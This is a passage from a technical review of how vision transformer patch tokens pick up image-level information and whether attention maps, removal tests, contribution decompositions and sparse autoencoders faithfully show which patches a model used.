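Suppose three patches have the values 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0 in some dimension, and smoothing changes them to 1.8, 0.4 and 1.0. Their scores are about 9, 4 and 0.5. With $K=1$ the summary's value is 2.0, and with $K=2$ it is 1.25. The patch with the largest value, 3.0, doesn't contribute because smoothing changed it too much.

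Shi, Yu and Yang justify the filter by arguing that foreground tokens vary less from one dimension to the next. This is hard to accept as it stands, since the order of a ViT's dimensions is arbitrary. Shuffling them consistently throughout the network would change the scores but not what the network computes. Training with the filter might give the order a meaning. Their own ablation suggests, however, that the filter matters much less than the selection. It compares ways of forming the summary in a text-supervised ViT-B/16:

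| Summary | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation, VOC (mIoU) | Segmentation, COCO (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| Largest value in each dimension | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=1$ | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=49$ | 55.8 | 75.8 | 18.5 |
| LaSt-ViT, $K=98$ | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |

Taking the largest value in each dimension, with no filter, accounts for 61 of the 65 points gained on VOC. The paper calls this improvement moderate, which is fair for COCO but not for VOC.

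The gradients could plausibly explain this. When the summary averages all patches, the grass tokens get the same gradient from the loss as the dog tokens, so they also move toward the caption's "dog". When a dimension of the summary comes only from selected patches, the other patches get no gradient through that dimension. This would also explain why averaging does so badly even though it connects every final patch token directly to the loss.

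LaSt-ViT raised PiB from 42.7 to 55.1 for the classifier, from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO (the paper gives DINO's starting score as 45.3 elsewhere). It also removed the high-norm tokens. A classifier with 32-pixel patches reached 64.8% accuracy with LaSt-ViT, compared with 64.3% with plain averaging, so the trade-off seen with windows and large patches is avoidable.

Downstream results all improved. Patch scores from DINO located objects in 64.4% of VOC 2007 images, compared with 61.9% for LOST on the ordinary DINO. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, text-based segmentation on VOC without the background class rose from 17.1 to 72.4 mIoU. Gains on ADE20K were smaller, with ViT-B/16 rising from 3.1 to 8.3 mIoU. SCLIP gets about twice that score from the original CLIP by changing its last attention layer, though it is helped by a sliding window.

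PiB is a slightly circular measure of success here. LaSt-ViT builds the summary from selected patches, so a high similarity between the two is partly due to how the summary is built. The segmentation results don't have this problem, because they compare patches with text or labels.

### What point-in-box leaves out

PiB uses only the highest-scoring patch in each image. If 80 patches on a dog score 0.60 and one patch of grass scores 0.61, the image counts as a failure. If one patch on the dog scores 0.61 and a hundred patches of grass score 0.60, it counts as a success, even though the second case is much closer to what lazy aggregation describes. PiB also depends on the size of the boxes. When a box covers 40% of the image, a random patch lands in it 40% of the time.

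A model can have a low PiB and still have patch tokens that separate objects well. DINO scores 45.3, yet its patch features work better with LOST than those of DINOv2, whether or not DINOv2 has registers. LOST compares patches only with each other, so it doesn't depend on how much they resemble [CLS].

The comparison with ResNet also has a weakness, because ResNet's summary is an average of the vectors it is compared with, while a ViT computes its final [CLS] from the patch tokens of the previous block. This difference probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. In the classifier with 32-pixel patches, averaging patches instead of using attention pooling raised the share of objects located on VOC 2007 only from 14.1% to 15.3%.

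Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, tested PiB in every layer of a DINO model during training. Shallow layers consistently scored higher than deep ones but were much worse for segmentation, which suggests that PiB does not measure the quality of patch tokens.

Shallow tokens haven't yet gathered the information that identifies a category. *UniSpace* (2026) followed visual tokens through a pretrained network and found that classification accuracy rose from 0.93% to 81.29% with depth, while the original pixels became much harder to recover from the tokens. A shallow token may accurately encode that its patch is brown and furry without containing anything that distinguishes a dog from a bear.

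PiB may also measure something different in early layers. Raghu and colleagues found that [CLS] is nearly the same for every image in the first blocks of a classifier. If that holds for DINO, PiB in those blocks measures which patches resemble a nearly fixed vector. The result could depend on texture or contrast, which are often stronger in objects than in their background, and would be weak evidence of where the image's meaning is.

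### Semantic diffusion and sparse attention

Su gives a somewhat different account, called semantic diffusion, in which image-level information spreads through the patch tokens further than the local content justifies. The main difference from lazy aggregation is that some global context is considered useful, and the problem is unselective mixing rather than the background itself.

Part of the evidence comes from adding [CLS] to the input of a segmentation layer. This improved the scores at all depths and removed most of the decline in the last layers. Su concludes that [CLS] still holds global information that the patch tokens lack. Another explanation is possible. Suppose each patch token is the sum of local content $\mathbf{l}_i$ and a multiple of the image summary, $\mathbf{x}_i=\mathbf{l}_i+a\mathbf{g}$. A linear layer that receives both can compute

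$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_i - a\mathbf{W}\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{l}_i$$

and so cancel the diffused part. In that case, [CLS] helps because it makes existing local content readable, not because it adds anything. The two explanations predict the same segmentation scores. The cancellation would be good news for localized inspection, since it would mean that diffusion hides local content without destroying it.

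Su replaces softmax in all layers with entmax-1.5, a stronger form of the entmax function that Zohra and colleagues used in CLIP:

$$\mathrm{entmax}_{1.5}(\mathbf{z})_i = \left[\frac{z_i-\tau}{2}\right]_+^2$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is set so that the weights sum to one. For the attention scores $(2,0,0)$, softmax gives about $(0.79,\,0.11,\,0.11)$. With entmax-1.5, $\tau=0$ and the weights are $(1,0,0)$. For the closer scores $(1,0,0)$, entmax-1.5 gives all three tokens some weight, about $(0.74,\,0.13,\,0.13)$, compared with $(0.58,\,0.21,\,0.21)$ for softmax. Unlike windowed attention, entmax-1.5 lets a patch attend to any other patch in the image if the score is high enough.

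Su trained four versions of DINO's ViT-S/16 for 200 epochs on ImageNet. The "separate processing" version treats [CLS] and patches differently inside the network.

| Version | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | VOC (mIoU) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Cityscapes (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINO | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 | 0.834 |
| Four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 | 0.814 |
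| Separate processing | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 | 0.829 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 | 0.829 |

The gain on VOC is large, at six points, but the gain on ADE20K is two points and on Cityscapes one. Depth estimation hardly changes. Su suggests that this is because the linear layer in the depth test already receives [CLS] and features from four layers. These results come from one small model trained for a fairly short time, without repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. The segmentation scores also don't establish that less image-level information reached the patches, since sparse attention might have helped in another way, such as by sharpening object boundaries.

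Zohra and colleagues' control experiments with CLIP support the idea that it matters which weights are removed. At an input resolution of 224 pixels, a ViT-B/16 with entmax in the last layer scored 21.8 on VOC. Removing the same number of weights at random gave 13.4, no better than softmax, and sharpening softmax with a lower temperature gave 19.4.

The same study shows that the tokens already contain a lot of unwanted content before the last layer. With ordinary softmax, removing that layer's residual connection, so that it outputs only what attention and the MLP add, raised the VOC score from 13.4 to 30.4. Sparse attention in the last layer can't remove content that arrives on the residual path, which is a reason to use sparse attention throughout training, as Su did.

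### Separate weights for [CLS] and patches

Marouani and colleagues trace part of the problem to the weights that [CLS] and the patches share. They measured similarities between tokens before and after each step of a DINOv2 ViT-L. Attention made [CLS] and the patches more similar, as expected. The layer normalization before attention brought the similarity between [CLS] and the patches close to zero, but left the patches about as similar to each other as before.

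One normalization with shared parameters can treat [CLS] and patch tokens differently because they use different dimensions. Take a [CLS] token $(4,2,0)$ and a patch token $(4,0,2)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting each token's mean gives $(2,0,-2)$ and $(2,-2,0)$, and the similarity falls to 0.5. If the learned gain then shrinks the shared first dimension to a tenth, the similarity falls to 0.01. After the same steps, a second patch at $(4,0,3)$ still has a similarity of 0.96 with the first patch. In the trained model, Marouani and colleagues found dimensions with large values in the patches and values near zero in [CLS], especially in late blocks.

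They conclude that the network uses capacity to keep the two kinds of token apart, and that separate weights would free that capacity for better features. Their best ViT-L has separate normalization layers throughout and separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the blocks, while the two kinds of token still attend to each other. It gained 2.2 points on both ADE20K and Cityscapes and 1.8 on VOC, with no extra computation.

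The extra parameters don't seem to be the reason. Separating the MLPs as well raised the parameter increase from 8% to 30% and lowered the average score. Separate query, key and value matrices without separate normalization did almost nothing. Where the separation happens also matters, since applying it to the second half of the blocks had no effect.

Another comparison is more informative about the dispute over high norms. The researchers repeated the experiment in models with four registers, models with an attention bias, and models with neither, and segmentation improved in all three. This suggests that outliers were not the only problem with DINOv2's patch tokens, since the models that had already dealt with outliers should otherwise have had little left to gain.

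The benefit varies by model and dataset. A ViT-B gained 1.9 points on Cityscapes but nothing on VOC, and a ViT-H gained 1.1 on ADE20K and very little elsewhere. Among DeiT-III models, which learn from class labels, the ViT-B improved but the ViT-L didn't. The ViT-L's segmentation score peaked around the middle of training and then dropped, erasing the gain. Marouani and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of any loss on patches. So the architecture can make it easier for patch tokens to keep useful content, but it apparently can't replace an objective that trains them to keep it.

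### Too little image-level meaning

In *CODI*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2 models with registers on ImageNet and examined where a linear segmentation layer made errors. The less attention a patch received from [CLS], the more frequent the errors were. [CLS] attended mostly to a few distinctive parts, such as a cat's eyes and mouth, while the errors occurred in places like the wheels of a bus.

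Their explanation relies on the same property of gradients that limits contrastive training. In the last block, the image-level loss reaches a patch in proportion to the attention from [CLS] to that patch. In a trained network, attention and gradient size had a correlation of 0.925. Patches that get little attention from [CLS] therefore end up encoding little about what the image shows. On this view, the wheel's token is poor because it does *not* encode that the wheel belongs to a bus.

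The remedy adds image-level information on purpose. CODI takes DINOv2's target for a masked patch, $P^{(i)}$, and mixes in some of the teacher's distribution for [CLS]:

$$\tilde{P}^{(i)} = (1-\alpha)\,P^{(i)} + \alpha\,P^{\text{[CLS]}}$$

If the patch's distribution over three categories is $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ and that of [CLS] is $(0,\,0.2,\,0.8)$, then $\alpha=0.1$ gives the patch a target of $(0.81,\,0.11,\,0.08)$, which is 90% its own distribution and 10% the image's.

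| Mixed into the target (ViT-S/14, 800 epochs) | VOC (mIoU) | ImageNet, nearest neighbors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3 | 76.9 |
| 10% [CLS] | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| 20% [CLS] | 71.5 | 77.2 |
| 50% [CLS] | 60.5 | 76.1 |
| 10% average of the patches | 69.8 | 76.6 |
| 10% uniform distribution | 62.5 | 75.8 |

Mixing a small amount of [CLS] into a patch's target helps a good deal, but a large amount does harm. Softer targets can improve training for unrelated reasons, so Dai and colleagues ran 100-epoch controls. Ordinary DINOv2 scored 61.4 on VOC, and using [CLS] from the same photograph raised the score to 65.2. Using [CLS] from a different photograph gave 62.1, and making the patch's own target equally soft gave 62.9. Softening therefore accounts for perhaps 1.5 of the 3.8 points, and the rest depends on information about that particular image. Most of the gain also came from patches with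 little attention, as the explanation predicts.

CODI made all patch tokens more alike. The average distance between patches of the same class fell from 0.68 to 0.59, and between patches of different classes from 0.92 to 0.84. Segmentation improved because the distance within classes shrank more than the distance between them. In a small model, CODI also did better than Gram anchoring, which keeps the relations between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint. When each method was applied to a finished DINOv2 model for the same number of steps, CODI reached 71.4 on VOC and Gram anchoring reached 70.2.

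### Where the explanations part ways

The explanations all imply that removing high-norm tokens isn't enough, and that a network can have an excellent summary of the image but mediocre patch representations. They differ on the mechanism, and some of the results favor one explanation over another.

Sharing weights between [CLS] and patches is evidently only one source of trouble. In the experiments of Shi, Yu and Yang, networks that averaged all patches, and so had no trained [CLS], did nearly as badly as those with attention pooling. Processing the patches alone and adding [CLS] only at the end doesn't help either. Marouani and colleagues tested CaiT, which has this design. Trained with DINOv2's method, it scored 43.5 on ADE20K, compared with 45.7 for the ordinary ViT and 47.3 for the ViT with separate weights for [CLS] and patches.

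Lazy aggregation and semantic diffusion both predict that restricting attention should help patches, but they differ on whether the problem is long-range attention or unselective attention. Windows are the right fix for long-range attention. If the problem is unselective attention, sparse weights should work as well without the loss of accuracy. Su's model kept its accuracy, while windows in every layer lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. This favors selectivity, but the two experiments used different training methods and measures, and nobody has yet compared windows and entmax in the same model.

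CODI's result is the hardest to reconcile with lazy aggregation. If background patches already held too much image-level meaning, adding even a little more to every masked patch should make segmentation worse. One possible explanation is that DINOv2, unlike the classifiers and CLIP models of Shi, Yu and Yang, gives patches their own targets, which may keep image-level content low enough for a little more to help. Another is that the extra 10% matters mainly for parts of the object, such as the wheels, and does little harm elsewhere.

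There may be no single mechanism, since Dai and colleagues had already found different causes for the late decline in segmentation performance in DINO and in MoCo v3.

### When context is a defect

For segmentation, a patch token should encode the category of its patch, and context often helps identify that category. A gray, wrinkled patch could be elephant skin or rock, and knowing that the picture shows an elephant makes skin more likely. Segmentation therefore works better when patch tokens carry some image-level information than when they carry none.

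Localized inspection has the stricter requirement that each token represent what its own patch shows. The token over the gray patch may use the rest of the image to interpret the patch, but it should not encode an elephant when the patch shows sky. The studies above mostly measure whether tokens lead to correct labels, which doesn't distinguish well between using context to interpret a patch and encoding an object from elsewhere in the image. A more direct test would replace the elephant with a rhinoceros, leave every sky pixel unchanged, and measure how much the sky tokens change.

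An experiment in *SiamJEPA* (Yamada, 2026) comes closer to showing the harm image-level information can do. SiamJEPA predicts a teacher's tokens for hidden patches, and an extra loss makes the summaries of two differently masked copies of the image agree. In one version, Yamada shuffled the teacher's patch tokens before computing the loss. The student then has to predict the token of a random patch from the same image, so its best guess is whatever the patches have in common.

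| ViT-B, ImageNet | Class from one random patch token (%) | Position of a patch, 196 choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in place | 30.0 | 94.3 |
| Targets shuffled | 54.2 | 18.7 |

Shuffling the targets made single tokens far better predictors of the image's class but far worse predictors of their own position in it. When Yamada switched back to unshuffled targets partway through training, position became readable again and classification kept improving, so a token can hold both kinds of information.

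A good image-level representation also doesn't require individual tokens to be informative. With the extra loss turned almost off and the targets in place, a classifier identified the class only 1.8% of the time from one random token, but 68.2% of the time from the average of all 196. Yamada ran each setting once, and the low figure may partly reflect the classifier having been fitted to averages. Still, the objective evidently strongly affects whether image-level meaning is in each token or only in the whole set.

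## Whether attention maps show which patches the model used

To find out why a ViT classified a picture as an airplane, people often look at the attention map, which shows how much weight [CLS] puts on each patch in the last layer. Reading this map as an explanation relies on what Lappe and Giese call the patch integration assumption, that the image summary is an average of the last layer's patch features, weighted by the map. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* argues that a background patch can carry information about the whole image, so a high weight on a patch may not show which part of the image mattered. The map could mislead even if each patch token described only its own patch, because [CLS] also draws on sources outside the patch grid.

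### What goes into the final [CLS]

For one attention head, and leaving out the output projection, [CLS] comes out of the last attention step as

$$\mathbf{o} = \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i\mathbf{v}_i}_{\text{patches}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j\mathbf{v}_j}_{\text{registers}} + \underbrace{a_{\text{CLS}}\mathbf{v}_{\text{CLS}}}_{\text{[CLS] itself}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{z}_{\text{CLS}}}_{\text{skip connection}}$$

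Here the $a$ are attention weights, the $\mathbf{v}$ are value vectors, and $\mathbf{z}_{\text{CLS}}$ is the [CLS] token from the previous block. The attention map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the first sum. The assumption is reasonable if that sum determines most of the output.

Lappe and Giese tested this on the four public DINOv2 models with registers (small, base, large and giant). Using photographs from COCO, they compared the total attention [CLS] gives to patches and to registers. Most of it goes to patches in the small and base models, but more goes to registers in the large and giant models. The giant model varies a lot between images, with [CLS] attending mainly to patches in some and attending to them very little in others.

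Attention shares alone don't show how much the registers contribute to the output, because a register with a large weight could have a short value vector or repeat what the patches contain. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the last layer's attention output from the patches alone and from the registers alone, setting attention to the other group to zero and leaving out the skip connection. They used CKA to compare each result with the output from both groups. In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match got worse as model size increased, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was.

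Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on full outputs, with one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and tested it on patch-only outputs from one new image per class. Its top-five accuracy was poor for the large and giant models. They conclude that the class information doesn't come from the patch features. This goes a little too far, since the patch-only outputs could hold class information in a form that a classifier trained on full outputs can't use.

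The result also seems to conflict with *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which reports that replacing the registers' outputs with averages left ImageNet accuracy unchanged. The results can both be true if [CLS] can also collect the registers' information from patches in earlier layers. The unmodified model would then use the registers' image-specific content without needing it, and the last layer's patch map wouldn't show that use.

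### A clean map with an unrelated output

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* showed that registers give cleaner attention maps. Lappe and Giese give an example from the giant model in which the map looks clean, but the patch contribution is nearly at right angles to the output that includes the registers, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. Not every image shows such a large gap.

The output is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the contribution of the patches and $\mathbf{r}$ is the contribution of the registers. Because the output includes $\mathbf{p}$, its similarity to $\mathbf{p}$ would be above zero if $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ were unrelated. The similarity is surprisingly close to zero, which means that the registers cancel the patch contribution along its own direction.

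A small case shows why the map gives no warning. Suppose an image has two patches and one register:

| Token | Attention | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 0.15 | (1, 0) | (0.15, 0) |
| Grass | 0.05 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) |
| Register | 0.80 | (−0.25, 0.125) | (−0.20, 0.10) |

The patches contribute $(0.15,\,0.05)$ and the full output is $(-0.05,\,0.15)$, so their cosine similarity is zero. Plotting software usually rescales the patch weights to make the map visible. If it divides them by the largest weight, the ear gets 1.00 and the grass 0.33. Now suppose the register gets no attention and the patches get 0.75 and 0.25. The output is then $(0.75,\,0.25)$, which points the same way as the patch contribution, but the rescaled map is the same as before. Reporting the registers' share of attention next to the map would at least distinguish the two cases.

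### Tokens that look identical but differ in content

Registers can usefully dominate an image's summary only if they contain information specific to that image. *SINDER* concluded that outlier tokens contain almost no such information, but probes by Darcet and colleagues suggested that they do contain it.

Lappe and Giese trace the disagreement to the few dimensions with enormous values, which dominate cosine similarity but which a linear probe or the attention step can ignore. For example, tokens $(100,\,3,\,-2)$ and $(100,\,-3,\,2)$ from two images would have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but a matrix that ignores the first dimension would use only $(3,\,-2)$ and $(-3,\,2)$, which are exact opposites.

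### The earlier summary on the skip connection

Even with the registers removed, the last block's attention map doesn't necessarily show which patches the model used. [CLS] enters that block with a summary built up over all the previous blocks, and the skip connection adds this summary to the output without any attention weight.

Lappe and Giese measured the effect in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. In the three smaller models, the patches and the skip connection both contribute substantially to the length of the output, and [CLS] changes direction sharply in the last layer. In the giant model, the skip connection dominates, and [CLS] is already close to its final direction one layer earlier. Length is a rough measure of influence because a few huge dimensions can inflate it, but CKA leads to a similar conclusion. In the larger models, patch-only outputs match the full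 output poorly.

The earlier summary also came from the image, so the giant model still uses the patches. The last layer's map doesn't show the blocks where [CLS] got most of its information. Smaller models may have the same problem. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that many layers contribute to the final [CLS] token of a ViT-B/32, while patch tokens depend mostly on their own layer. That analysis concerns MLPs rather than attention, so it doesn't contradict the good results for the base DINOv2 model.

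Lappe and Giese suggest that the larger models have more capacity than they need and finish the summary before the last layer. But the giant model also differs from the other three in how it was trained, because they are distilled from it. Distillation might help explain why the giant model behaves differently, but it can't explain everything, because the distilled large model also relies on registers.

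They advise building models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, so that the summary has to come from the final patch tokens. Something else must then keep global information out of the patches, and they suggest regularizing patch tokens directly, as *SINDER* does, although that could lose local detail. CaiT, which adds [CLS] only near the end, comes close to this design, but it segmented images less well than an ordinary ViT in tests by Marouani and colleagues.

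Nobody has yet compared two models of the same size, one required to satisfy the assumption and the other given registers. Lappe and Giese say this comparison is needed to find out whether making the map faithful lowers accuracy on whole-image tasks. They tested only DINOv2, so their results can't show how the training objective affects whether the assumption holds.

### Smooth maps and maps that find objects

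An attention map can look smooth and highlight objects without explaining the model's output, though people easily take both properties as evidence that it does.

Attention rollout is a good example of a smooth map that isn't very informative. It combines the attention matrices $\mathbf{A}_\ell$ of all layers, averaged over heads, and adds the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ to represent the skip connections:

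$$\mathbf{R}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{A}_\ell+\mathbf{I})\,\mathbf{R}_{\ell-1}$$

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods, which score parts of an image by their importance to the output. On a ViT-B/16, attention rollout's maps changed least when the image was slightly altered, but they were nearly flat, which left them little room to change. The highest-scoring point on the map fell inside the object's bounding box in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Rollout also did worst of the 13 methods in one test of whether hiding high-scoring pixels changes the output.

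How well attention maps locate objects depends a good deal on the training method. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over heads, marked the patches with attention above the mean and compared them with the object's true outline.

| Public model | Overlap with the object (mIoU) |
|---|---|
| DeiT III, large (class labels) | 38.2 |
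| CLIP, large (captions) | 47.1 |
| DINOv2, large | 52.4 |
| DINOv2, large, with registers | 53.7 |
| DINOv2, base, with registers | 65.6 |
| DINOv2, giant, with registers | 55.6 |

The giant model's map finds objects slightly better than the large model's, even though Lappe and Giese found that the giant model's patch features represent the output less well. So a map that scores better at finding objects doesn't necessarily explain the output better.

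Factors other than the objective also influence these scores. When Nozawa and colleagues trained their own large models on ImageNet with DINOv2's method, overlap was 51.9 without registers and 63.7 with them. That difference is almost as big as the gap between the public DeiT III and DINOv2 models. They then added losses that train selected attention heads to represent particular regions, which raised overlap to 67.3 but lowered nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 80.3%.

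It's less clear what the map should explain in masked models. *Pretext Matters* (2026) found that MAE's attention on medical images is scattered, with little of it on clinically relevant areas. But MAE's loss has no target for [CLS], so the map shows how the network forms a vector it never learned to use as a summary.

### Removing patches

To test whether an attention map shows what caused a model's output, researchers have to change something and see how the output responds. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions. The pattern observed in a network therefore may not be the reason for its prediction.

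The usual test removes patches in the order the map ranks them. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out the 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. If the ranking is good, the model's performance drops early in the first run and late in the second. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two performance curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and three other methods scored 0.34 to 0.38. On photographs containing two classes of object, rollout fell to 0.15, while the others reached 0.40 to 0.46. Rollout probably did worse there because it gives one map for the whole image, so it can't separate the evidence for a dog from the evidence for a bicycle.

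In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) ran a similar test on a ViT-B, first removing the parts each method ranked most important. A higher score means the model's predictions changed sooner. On ImageNet, a random order scored 26.5, rollout 35.4 and raw attention 44.6. GenAtt, which combines attention with gradients, scored 58.2, and the best of their corrected gradient methods scored 63.9. Raw attention thus contains information about which patches matter, but much less than other methods extract from the same network.

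The ranking of these methods varies. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested a small ViT on defect patterns in semiconductor wafers. Rollout had a deletion score of 0.21 and last-layer attention 0.37, where lower is better. On MVTec, a set of product photographs, last-layer attention was the worst method tested, and rollout also did worse than RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect.

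Removal tests can mislead because an image full of blank squares looks unlike anything in training, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the missing content. The choice of measure also matters. Nishankar and colleagues found that one standard measure, faithfulness correlation, couldn't distinguish the methods. Its averages ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2.

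Experimenters can also change tokens inside the network instead of pixels. In the final layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues replaced the outlier tokens, which had attracted a lot of attention, with nearby normal ones. Replacing them improved matching between images and captions, with the first result on COCO correct 37.5% of the time, up from 35.3%.

### Contributions instead of weights

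An attention weight doesn't show what a patch adds to the output. A contribution-based method multiplies the weight by the transformed value vector, so that it measures both. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the attention part of CLIP's summary as a sum over patches $i$, layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

$$\sum_{i,\ell,h}\mathbf{c}_{i,\ell,h}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_{i,\ell,h} = \mathbf{P}\,a_i^{\ell,h}\,\mathbf{W}_{VO}^{\ell,h}\,\mathbf{z}_i^{\ell-1}$$

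The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{VO}$ combines the value and output projections, and $\mathbf{P}$ maps the result into the space that images share with text. The formula leaves out layer normalization, which is treated separately.

Replacing a layer's direct contribution to [CLS] with its average over many images tests how much that contribution matters. Doing this for every attention layer except the last four barely changed accuracy, and doing it for all the MLPs lowered accuracy by one to three points. An attention map of the last layer alone therefore covers only part of what [CLS] receives. Earlier layers still matter indirectly, because they produce the tokens that the last four layers process.

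They also tested whether the attributions identify something the model uses. When they removed the heads associated with the background on a dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 48% to 73%. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the decomposition to other ViTs, including those that attend within windows.

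In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared contributions with patch tokens in the last block of a CLIP ViT-B/16. They used COCO's labeled boxes to compare each vector with the text for the object's category.

| Vector for each patch | Objects classified correctly (%) | Best-matching patch inside the box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the patch's own attention | 35.7 | 48.9 |
| The same after the skip connection | 15.1 | 19.2 |
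| Final patch token | 11.3 | 19.9 |
| Contribution to [CLS] | 43.1 | 65.7 |

Local information is much easier to read from a patch's contribution to [CLS] than from the patch's final token, and most of the loss happens when the skip connection adds the earlier token back in. These results still come from tests of finding objects, so the better reason to treat contributions as explanations is that they add up to the attention output, which attention weights don't.

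Even an exact measure of a token's contribution doesn't show which pixels the token's information came from. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from a ViT that counts objects. Copying one object's middle-layer token from a two-object image to the same object's position in a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the token already held information about more than its own object. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) likewise found that the patches where a feature is most active are often not the ones that cause it to activate. Tracing the effect back to the input identified the causal patches better.

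### Equal outputs, opposite maps

Another popular kind of map doesn't use attention. It is made by applying the model's classifier to each patch token as if it were [CLS]. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) measured how often the average score for the correct class is higher on the object than on the background. It covers dozens of models and is the broadest comparison of objectives in this area.

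| Model | Images where the object scores higher (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (class labels) | 98.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 (class labels) | 92.2 |
| DeiT-S/16 (class labels) | 1.4 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5 |
| DINOv2 base, with registers | 97.9 |
| DINOv2 large, with registers | 41.1 |
| DINOv2 giant, with registers | 96.8 |

Every contrastive image-text model tested gave inverted maps, with the background scoring higher than the foreground in most images. Models trained on labels usually gave the expected map, but the small DeiT didn't, so training on labels doesn't guarantee it. The giant DINOv2 model did well on this test despite its unreliable attention map, perhaps because its classifier also uses the average of the final patch tokens.

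Schaffer and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer transformer can classify optimally with either kind of map. A simplified version of their argument uses two patches, an object with evidence 3 for the class and background with evidence 1. The [CLS] token starts at zero, attention adds $\alpha$ times the total evidence to every token, and the classifier divides by $\alpha$. [CLS] then scores 4 for any nonzero $\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$, the patch tokens become 11 and 9, so the object scores 5.5 and the background 4.5. With $\alpha=-2$, they become −5 and −7, so the object scores 2.5 and the background 3.5, even though the background has less evidence for the class.

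A loss computed from [CLS] is the same for both versions, because their predictions are identical. Which version training produces therefore depends on other features of training, and partly on chance. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small ViTs on artificial images, changing only the random seed sometimes switched the result from one kind of map to the other.

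## Inspecting concepts and anomalies patch by patch

Applying the classifier to each patch token, as Schaffer and colleagues did, shows only how the token scores on the classifier's own classes. Other tools can show which concepts a token encodes or how far it is from anything in a set of normal images. They could help an inspector monitor what a model represents about one part of a scene, provided that the token at that location describes that location. Few studies apply the same tool to models with different objectives, but in those that do, DINOv2 and DINOv3 usually locate things best.

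### Three tools for reading a token

Training a linear probe on single patches requires a label for each patch, such as "rust" or "no rust". The trained probe then scores every patch of a new image, but only for the labeled property.

Patches can also be compared with a list of phrases, so that each patch is labeled with the closest phrase, but this works poorly with CLIP's unmodified patch tokens. A variant is possible in models that pass patch tokens to a language model. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the language model's output layer to the image positions at every layer of LLaVA 1.5. The resulting words described the image better in later layers.

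A sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor phrases. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called concepts or features, and rewrites each token as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then work out what a concept means, usually from the images that activate it most. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the token $\mathbf{x}$ into activations $\mathbf{s}$, most of them zero, and a decoder turns these back into an approximate token $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

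$$\mathbf{s} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the activations and so favors using few concepts.

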